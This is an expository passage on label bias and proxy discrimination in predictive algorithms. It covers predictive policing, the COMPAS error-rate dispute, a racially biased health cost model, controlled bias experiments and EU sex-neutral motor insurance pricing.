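Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding some of the records. After the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball is the other colour. If A's share of the urn is x and the true crime rates are λA and λB, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is x × λA × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black ball is (1 − x) × λB × x. Both contain x(1 − x), so new balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates, regardless of where the officer has been going. The rule would keep one-third of the 100 records from Northside, which gets two-thirds of the patrols, and two-thirds of Southside's 50. This would remove the false difference by leaving about 33 records in each district.

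A department could apply this filter to PredPol's inputs without changing the software. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's unfiltered predictions swung widely and did not settle at the correct rates, while the filtered ones fluctuated around them. But the filter corrects only for where the police go. It assumes that they find crime at the true rate once they arrive, so if officers in Northside also search more people per hour, the filtered records will still overstate crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when recorded crime does not follow actual crime, and that crime reporting is known to vary by area and type.

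Evidence from real deployments is thinner, partly because companies have not published their predictions. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed predictions that PredPol had made for police departments and found that they were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. PredPol's founders had earlier reported from Los Angeles that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That would make the software no worse than the analysts, but analysts often rely on the same police records, so the comparison can't show that either was right. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing cost, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing two months later.

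### COMPAS and the dispute over error rates

Courts and prisons use predictions about individuals. One of the best-known tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now Equivant. It scores a person from 1 to 10 using their criminal file and answers from an interview, which cover matters such as criminal history, criminal associates and drug use. Race is not an input. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out that the documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so COMPAS, too, predicts arrests.

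In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It had obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where judges used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica followed 7,214 defendants for two years and counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS's developer labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

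| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Share scoring 5 or more, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Share scoring 4 or less, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Share rearrested, among those scoring 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the two middle rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high score. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score.

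Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias and pointed to the last row, which shows that among people with a high score, roughly the same proportion of each race were arrested again. A closely related property is calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome, whatever their group. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes the company's defence as a claim of calibration, in which a score of 4 corresponds to the same risk of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race in the Broward data.

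ProPublica's data had a flaw, but it does not affect the main complaint. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the file included too many reoffenders, because ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the proportion of high scorers who reoffended. The error rates in the middle rows barely change.

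The two sides were therefore both right about the figures, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes. Chouldechova showed why with an identity that links the four rows of the table:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those flagged as high risk who reoffend.
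- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The score flags 65% of them, or 325 people. These must make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags about 542 people in total, including about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore about 43%.

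In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The score flags about 433 people, of whom 260 are among the group's 400 reoffenders and 173 do not reoffend. With 600 non-reoffenders in the group, the false positive rate is about 29%. The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, yet a person who does not reoffend is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

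The identity holds for any score with a cut-off, whatever its inputs. If two groups have different base rates and a flag is equally reliable in both, the false positive rates or the false negative rates must differ, unless every flag is correct. A gap in error rates like the one in Broward therefore doesn't prove that a developer treated race improperly. Deleting race from the inputs can't prevent the gap. A score that predicts arrest accurately will be higher on average for a group that the police arrest more often, and previous arrests carry much of that difference into the score.

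The identity does not determine which kind of equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping flags equally reliable, would require the score to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's figures. The reliability of a flag could instead be allowed to differ, for example by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but that treats people differently because of race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used Broward data on violent crime to test several such rules, and estimated that each would increase violent reoffending and lead to the detention of some low-risk defendants.

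Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that it is usually better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. They regard error rates as a poor test of fairness because the rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the decision-maker treats people. Their argument is persuasive if the risk estimates are sound, but error rates still matter to the people who are misclassified. Chouldechova's analysis implies that if a high score added a year to a sentence, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who also would not have reoffended.

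### What the identity leaves open

Every term in the identity depends on knowing who reoffended, and both ProPublica and Northpointe used arrests to decide this. Suppose half of the people in each group of the worked example reoffend, but the police arrest all 500 reoffenders in the first group and only 400 of the 500 in the second. The recorded base rates are then 0.5 and 0.4, as before, and the 100 reoffenders who escaped arrest are recorded as not having reoffended.

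If the score flags those 100 at the same rate as other reoffenders, 65 of them are among the 433 people flagged in the second group. Then 325 of the 433, or 75%, actually reoffended, compared with 60% of those flagged in the first group. The actual false positive rates are 43% in the first group and 22% in the second, a wider gap than the one calculated from arrest records. The score passes Northpointe's test only when reoffending is measured by arrests, because people flagged in the first group are actually less likely to reoffend than those flagged in the second.

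Researchers cannot use arrest records alone to distinguish this situation from one in which the groups actually reoffend at different rates. Chouldechova warns that tests of a score's fairness may mislead if the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another. Researchers need outside evidence about offending, such as the drug survey that Lum and Isaac used, but no such survey exists for many crimes.

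### Scores that ignore sex

Leaving out a protected attribute can also harm the group it was meant to protect. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal history. A score that ignores sex tends to overestimate women's risk because it mostly reflects the rate for men, who make up most defendants.

In Broward County, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern across the range of scores. Among people who scored 7, less than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman who scored 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man who scored 5, but a judge who detained everyone scoring 6 or more would detain the woman and release the man. Northpointe offered a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

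Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a decision-maker who knows about this difference and ignores it discriminates against women. Taking account of sex would let courts detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety. Their argument assumes that arrests record men's and women's offences equally well. If police are more lenient with women, part of the gap is label bias, and a score adjusted for sex would reproduce that leniency. The same reasoning could support adding race to a score wherever race improves prediction, which is a good reason to examine the labels before accepting the argument.

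The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS's use of sex in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the score in sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe kept its formula secret and partly because the score took account of sex.

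Because COMPAS's method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used sex. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that everyone took the same assessment and that COMPAS then compared each person with others of the same sex. The first method would raise a man's score, while the second would lower it because men are a riskier group on average.

The court did not decide which account was correct. It accepted that a tool that does not distinguish between men and women will misclassify both, and held that using sex "promotes accuracy that ultimately inures to the benefit of the justice system including defendants". This reasoning fits Loomis's account of the tool better than the state's. If COMPAS ranks women only against other women, a woman who scores 7 may well pose less risk than a man who scores 7, the error that using sex was supposed to correct.

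The court also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence, and the judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings, including that some researchers have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

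Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee under which American courts most closely scrutinize distinctions by sex, so the court did not rule on it. He did cite *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Oklahoma had offered statistics to justify the difference, but the Supreme Court held that "loose-fitting generalities" about the drinking habits of groups were not enough.

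## A health programme that measured need by past spending

Medical bills understate illness where patients get less treatment, just as police records understate offending where the police catch fewer offenders. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to give them to the patients who need the most care. The algorithm did not use race as an input, unlike some clinical formulas of the time.

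The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so the gap was not just a result of how doctors record diagnoses. Judging by earlier research, the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

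Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. The researchers simulated selection by health instead, replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped were equally healthy, and the share of Black patients rose to 46.5%.

A check of selection rates would have missed the disadvantage to Black patients, which shows up only when someone compares selection with illness. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, and the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. A test like the four-fifths rule would have identified white patients as the disadvantaged group, because their selection rate was about 63% of the rate for Black patients.

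### How an accurate forecast of cost understated need

The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It predicted spending well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. For spending, the score was roughly calibrated by race, the property Northpointe claimed for COMPAS. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model for this reason.

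Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Part of the gap came from differences in which illnesses they had, but the gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

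Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic illness on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients. A white patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four will each cost $6,000 a year, so a model that predicts costs accurately gives them the same score. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, a Black patient needs four illnesses to qualify, one more than a white patient.

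Deleting race could not have fixed this problem, because the developer had already left race out. The model could still learn the difference in spending from last year's bills. In the example, a white patient and a Black patient with four illnesses each would have had bills of $8,000 and $6,000 respectively, and the best forecast is that each patient's bill will be the same in the coming year.

A model given only the number of illnesses would have predicted the same cost for both patients, so using fewer inputs can sometimes limit the damage from a bad label. But a developer who judges the model by how well it predicts cost will want to keep last year's bills, since they are likely to be among the best predictors. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to study how the choice of inputs matters.

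Collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped either. With more patients, a model estimates the average cost of each kind of patient more precisely, but average cost is still the wrong quantity. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients, about 74 times as many as in the hospital sample, it found that Black patients still had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

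### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and none used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
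|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%. The new model was worse at finding the most expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those with high avoidable costs. Avoidable costs matter more here because these programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. The proportion of Black patients was still well below the 46.5% in the earlier simulation, at least partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

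The hospital's doctors, who had the final say on many patients, did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, their share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised their share to 26.9%.

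### What the developer and regulators did next

The study did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same patients, inputs and training process, the new label reduced the excess conditions by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The researchers hoped to build the improvement into a future version.

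UnitedHealth said publicly that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but hospitals were using the scores to decide who needed care.

On 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to the company's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", which is the reasoning behind disparate impact.

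Federal regulation depends more on a model's inputs. Under *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), covered health organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify patient care tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Neither duty applies to a model with none of these inputs, however badly its developer chose the label. The algorithm in the study would be covered, but only because it used age and sex, which did not cause the problem. The rule survived a court challenge to its provisions on gender identity, and the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions are in force.

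In July 2026, however, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The department will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. A hospital that adopted a cost model in good faith would probably face little risk of liability under these regulations, even if the model passed over sicker Black patients. LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of care for older people, notes that in 2001 the Supreme Court barred individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. The change therefore leaves individuals with effectively no recourse against disparate impact under that law.

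Others have since tested how far the problem extends. The consulting firm Milliman (2020) applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. It found no sign of bias in the models, which predict from diagnoses, but this is weak evidence because Milliman was testing its own product. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same choice between cost and illness, and reports that it could identify the least biased label from the records of only 1,024 patients.

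Medicare uses predicted spending to set its payments to private insurance plans. Predicting cost is more natural here than when measuring need, since the payments are meant to cover costs, but the predictions can still reproduce past underspending. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* warns that adding marginalised groups to the formula as predictors can reinforce inequities in the data. If plans have spent less on a group, a model that uses group membership may learn to pay plans less for members of that group.

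Diagnoses can also be a poor label, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have a disease that nobody has recorded. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on blood test results. Each model chose 10% of participants for testing. The model trained on diabetes diagnoses found 32% of non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, while the model trained on blood test results found 89%. The change of label made no difference for white participants.

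Most of that gain came from testing more non-white participants. With the better label, the new model selected 74% of those with no recorded diabetes, up from 26%. In both cases, only about 3% of those selected had the disease, compared with 2.6% of the whole group, so neither model was much better than chance at choosing which non-white participants to test.

### Experiments that vary one bias at a time

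In real data, a bad label usually comes mixed with other faults, so it is hard to tell which one causes the most discrimination. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, separated these faults by deliberately damaging existing datasets. Five datasets were tables, covering income, employment, credit, reoffending and local rates of violent crime, and two were collections of medical images, one of chest X-rays and one of skin conditions. The researchers used the income data twice, once to compare men with women and once to compare married with unmarried people. All the models were blind to the protected attribute.

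Ceccon and colleagues created underrepresentation by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They created label bias by changing the same percentages of that group's favourable labels, such as "good credit", to unfavourable ones. (For the medical images, the favourable label was the presence of a condition, because it leads to treatment.) They left the test data unaltered and trained each model ten times.

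They measured discrimination mainly by comparing how often a model recognised people in each group whose true label was favourable. For example, if a model recognises 80% of creditworthy older applicants but 70% of creditworthy younger ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. Like Isley and colleagues, they measured the strength of proxies by how often a second model could tell members of the two groups apart using the remaining features. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The table shows the average gaps, in percentage points.

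| Data and groups compared | Strength of proxies | Unaltered data | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | over 99% | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, by marital status | 99% | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Local violent crime, by race | 98% | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, by sex | 93% | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 89% | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
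| Credit, by age | 79% | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, by race | 69% | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 68% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data usually made little difference. The clearest exception was income by sex, where the gap rose from 8 to 21 points when all women were removed. Changing a fifth of women's favourable labels did as much harm.

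Label bias widened the gap most when the data contained strong proxies. In the top four rows, where the remaining features almost revealed a person's group, changing all the labels produced gaps of 48 to 67 points. In the bottom two, the same change caused no statistically significant increase. Removing the strongest proxies one at a time from the income and employment data progressively reduced the effect of label bias on the gap.

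The lender's 100 identical files show why, since deleting sex forced the model to give everyone the same prediction. When proxies are weak, a blind model can't separate the group with altered labels from the other, so the error spreads over both. The gap stays small, but the model may become less accurate for both groups. In the employment data, it correctly identified fewer of the advantaged group's favourable cases as well. When proxies are strong, nearly all of the error can fall on the disadvantaged group, much as it would if the model used the protected attribute.

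Ceccon and colleagues also found that, with a fifth of the labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the disadvantaged group was left out of training than when it was included. A model trained only on the other group learns from correct labels. But most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are weak grounds for excluding anyone. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce, high-quality data on disadvantaged groups for testing in preference to training.

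The experiments probably understate how much representation can matter. Leaving people out of the training data does little harm if the same features predict the outcome in both groups, as they apparently did in most of these datasets. It could do much more harm where a disease looks different in one group. The label errors were also simpler than real ones, since the researchers changed only favourable labels in one group. In the hospital algorithm's data, patients' costs understated their needs by varying amounts, depending on what care each patient had missed.

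The test data were "unbiased" only in that the researchers had not altered them. The reoffending data came from ProPublica's COMPAS files, so their supposedly true labels still depended on whom the police had arrested. The experiments can therefore measure the harm from bias the researchers added, but not from bias already in the data. Ceccon and colleagues propose ways to detect label bias from a dataset alone, but acknowledge that label bias may be impossible to distinguish from a real difference between groups. They advise developers to try several labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness.

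## Motor insurance after the European ban on pricing by sex

A motor insurer has a better label than a police force or a hospital because its model predicts the cost of a customer's claims, which is what the insurer will have to pay. There is therefore less reason to distrust the records. The European ban on pricing by sex lets researchers study the effect of deleting a protected attribute separately from the effect of biased records, in a case where the attribute helped to predict the outcome.

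### What the court decided in Test-Achats

Insurers priced by sex because sex predicted claims and was easy to ask about. A motor insurer wants to charge each customer according to their risk of causing an accident, but it can't know that risk when it sells the policy, so it sorts customers into groups and relies on each group's record. Men cause serious accidents more often than women, so men generally paid more.

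In 2004 the EU adopted Directive 2004/113, on the equal treatment of men and women in goods and services. For new contracts, Article 5(1) prohibited using sex in ways that led to different premiums or benefits for individuals. But Article 5(2) let member states allow proportionate differences where sex was "a determining factor in the assessment of risk" and accurate data supported them. Every member state eventually allowed such differences in at least one type of insurance, and the exemption had no end date.

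Belgium allowed insurers to price by sex only in life insurance. In 2008 the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law, which led that court to ask the European Court of Justice whether the EU exemption permitting such pricing was valid. Although the case concerned Belgian life insurance, the ruling also ended pricing by sex in motor insurance across the EU.

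The Council of the European Union, which had adopted the directive, defended the exemption with the insurers' usual argument from actuarial accuracy. On this argument, equal treatment means treating like cases alike and different cases differently. If men and women pose different risks, their situations are not comparable, and an insurer that charges them different premiums is only charging each group for its own risk.

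The court rejected this on 1 March 2011, in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). It did not question the statistics, but held that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the legislation that distinguishes between them. This directive was meant to introduce unisex premiums and described any departure from them as an exemption, so it was already based on the premise that men and women were comparable for insurance. An exemption with no time limit worked against that purpose and was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

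This is a narrow answer to the actuarial argument, because it relies on an inconsistency within one directive and doesn't explain why a real difference in average risk should not count. Kokott (2010), the court's advocate general, whose advice does not bind the judges, had given a fuller answer in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*. She argued that no insurer could be allowed to charge by skin colour for the risk of skin cancer, and that the law should protect people just as strongly against distinctions by sex, which they cannot choose either. Life expectancy and accidents also depend on people's work, habits and social conditions. Insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for these factors because it was convenient.

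Kokott's last point resembles the objection to an employer who assumes that women lack the strength for a job. It is weaker in insurance, because an employer can test an applicant's strength, but nobody can test in advance whether a driver will crash. Kokott accepted that insurers have to generalise from groups, and the dispute was over which groups they may use. Even so, Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, describes the ruling as a sharp departure from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports.

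Insurers may still hold data on sex after the ruling. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), they may use sex to estimate their total claims and may aim advertising at men or women. They may also use factors that correlate with sex, as long as these are "true risk factors in their own right". The size of a car's engine qualifies, even if men drive more powerful cars on average, but a driver's own size or weight does not.

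That test determines which factors an insurer may use, but not how much it may charge for them. This matters because a factor can be both a true risk factor and a proxy for sex.

### How a price without sex still depends on it

Four actuaries set out the mathematics in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022). Let X stand for the features that an insurer may use, such as the type of car, and D for the customer's sex. The aware price, μ(X, D), is the expected cost of claims for customers with those features and of that sex. If the insurer deletes sex from its data, the most accurate price it can calculate from X alone is the blind price:

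blind price = Σ μ(X, d) × P(d | X)

The sum runs over the two values of d, woman and man. P(d | X) is the proportion of the insurer's customers with features X whose sex is d.

Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of small and large cars, with these expected claims:

| | Women | Men | Men's share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | £300 | £500 | 20% |
| Large car | £400 | £600 | 80% |

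A large car adds £100 to expected claims whoever drives it, and a man's expected claims are £200 higher than a woman's in the same type of car. An aware insurer charges the four amounts in the table. A blind insurer charges everyone with a small car 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 500 = £340, and everyone with a large car 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = £560.

The blind prices for large and small cars differ by £220, of which £100 comes from the car itself and £120 from the driver's sex. The driver of a large car is 60 percentage points more likely to be a man than the driver of a small one, and 60% of the £200 difference between men and women is £120.

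In effect, the blind model uses the car to estimate how likely the driver is to be a man, and sets the price accordingly. This happens without anyone programming it or calculating P(d | X), because the average claims for each type of car already depend on how many of its drivers are men. Most people with large cars are men, so a woman with one pays £560, which is £160 more than her expected claims. A man with a small car pays £160 less than his expected claims.

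Lindholm and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks trained on 100,000 simulated health insurance customers. In the simulation, only women aged 20 to 40 had costs from childbirth, smoking had no effect on those costs, and 80% of smokers were women. When the researchers left sex out of the training data, the model predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers.

The guess can also hide a real risk. If men instead drove 80% of the small cars and 20% of the large ones, the blind prices would be £460 for a small car and £440 for a large one. The insurer would charge less for large cars, even though any given driver costs more to insure in a large car.

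### A price without the guess

To remove the guess, Lindholm and colleagues replace P(d | X) with weights that are the same for every customer, which they write as P*(d):

discrimination-free price = Σ μ(X, d) × P*(d)

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls each sex's share of all the insurer's customers the most natural choice for P*(d). In the example this is one half, so the price is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 500 = £400 for a small car and £500 for a large one. The £100 difference is exactly what the larger car adds to expected claims. "Discrimination-free" is a technical term here, and the researchers do not claim that the price satisfies the law of any particular country.

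| | Aware | Blind | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, small car | £300 | £340 | £400 |
| Woman, large car | £400 | £560 | £500 |
| Man, small car | £500 | £340 | £400 |
| Man, large car | £600 | £560 | £500 |
| Average for women | £320 | £384 | £420 |
| Average for men | £580 | £516 | £480 |
| Gap between the averages | £260 | £132 | £60 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 6,400 | 10,000 |

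Deleting sex cuts the gap between men's and women's average premiums from £260 to £132, and removing the guess about the driver's sex cuts it to £60. The last £60 remains because more men drive large cars, which cost more to insure whoever is driving. A gap in average premiums therefore does not prove that an insurer uses the car as a proxy for sex. Closing the gap completely would require charging the same for both types of car.

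The mean squared error compares each customer's price with that customer's expected claims. It rises when the insurer deletes sex, and again when the insurer corrects the blind prices by removing the guess. The second rise is unavoidable because the blind price is the most accurate price the insurer can base on the car alone. A test of accuracy would favour the blind prices over the corrected ones, as one favoured the penalties at St George's, but here the correction really does make the prices less accurate.

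Most women in the example pay more after the correction. Eight in ten have small cars and pay £400 instead of £340, while the two in ten with large cars pay £500 instead of £560. The formula stops the car from acting as a stand-in for sex, but it isn't designed to make insurance cheaper for women. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that it does not try to correct for past or present injustice and works the same way whichever sex costs more to insure.

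An insurer needs data on sex to calculate the corrected price, because it has to estimate men's and women's claims separately for each type of car before averaging them. However, it does not need to ask new customers their sex to quote a price. An insurer that had deleted sex from all its records could still calculate £340 and £560, but it could not tell that only £100 of the difference was due to the car. Data on sex is fairly easy to obtain, but data on religion or sexual orientation is harder, because customers may find the question intrusive or answer it untruthfully, and the law may limit what an insurer can collect.

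With customer shares as the weights, the formula also has a causal interpretation if sex influences both people's choice of car and their claims, the car influences claims, and nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of car and the claims. The corrected price for a large car is then what claims would cost on average if the insurer could assign large cars without regard to sex. If careful drivers tend to choose small cars, this interpretation fails because part of the £100 reflects their care, although the price would still not depend on guessing a customer's sex.

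### What happened to British premiums

Most forecasts before the ban predicted higher premiums for women. New Law Journal's *Court rules gender-based insurance premiums are unlawful* (2011) cites research for the Association of British Insurers that predicted a 25% rise in motor premiums for young women. The Treasury expected women to pay a total of over £900 million more a year, according to Out-Law's *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says*. Britain then amended the *Equality Act* to apply the ruling to contracts made from 21 December 2012.

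Most of the first figures after the ban showed a rise in young women's premiums, but the size of the rise varied. The price comparison website Uswitch (2013) looked at quotes for over 20,000 drivers and reported a 50% rise for women aged 17 and 18. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013) reports a rise of £231 for women aged 17 to 19. An index from the comparison site Confused.com and the consultancy Towers Watson showed a 16.4% rise for women aged 17 to 20 between September and December 2012, and a 10.7% fall for men of the same age (Insurance Age's *Young women drivers impacted by EU gender directive*).

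Uswitch reported that, across all ages, average premiums rose by 8% for women and fell by 6% for men, narrowing the gap from 14% to 2%. A longer comparison suggests that women did better than this. Newcastle University (2016) cites a GoCompare study of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013, in which premiums fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9.

That overall fall can't be attributed to the ban. Claims Journal's *Female Drivers in the UK Still Benefit From Lower Car Insurance Premiums* (2012) reports that average premiums had already dropped by 10.6% in the year before October 2012. In a falling market, a woman's premium could have fallen or stayed flat and still been higher than it would have been without the ban.

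This evidence is weak. Most of it comes from comparison websites, which wanted publicity and counted the prices quoted to people shopping around, not the premiums customers paid. The ages and months differ between sets of figures, and none includes a comparison group unaffected by the ban. The Confused.com index is the most useful because it follows young men and young women over the same months, and a general fall in prices would have affected both. The evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that young women's quotes rose relative to young men's around the time of the ban, but it does not allow a reliable estimate of how much.

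Newcastle University also points out, correctly, that the court never told insurers to raise women's premiums and that they could have lowered men's instead. But lowering men's premiums would have been expensive. If the insurer in the example charged men what it had charged women, it would collect an average of £350 per customer and pay an average of £450 in claims.

The gap between men's and women's premiums later widened again. Motoring Research's *Car insurance gender gap GROWS since EU equality directive* reports figures for August 2017 from another comparison site, comparethemarket.com. Men paid an average of £821 and women £649, a difference of 27%, compared with 20% before the ban. The site's head of motor insurance saw this as a sign that the directive had made little difference. In *Gender & Car Insurance Statistics in the UK* (2025), Zego, a company that sells motor insurance, reported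 that men were still paying more and attributed this to riskier driving, costlier claims and more powerful cars.

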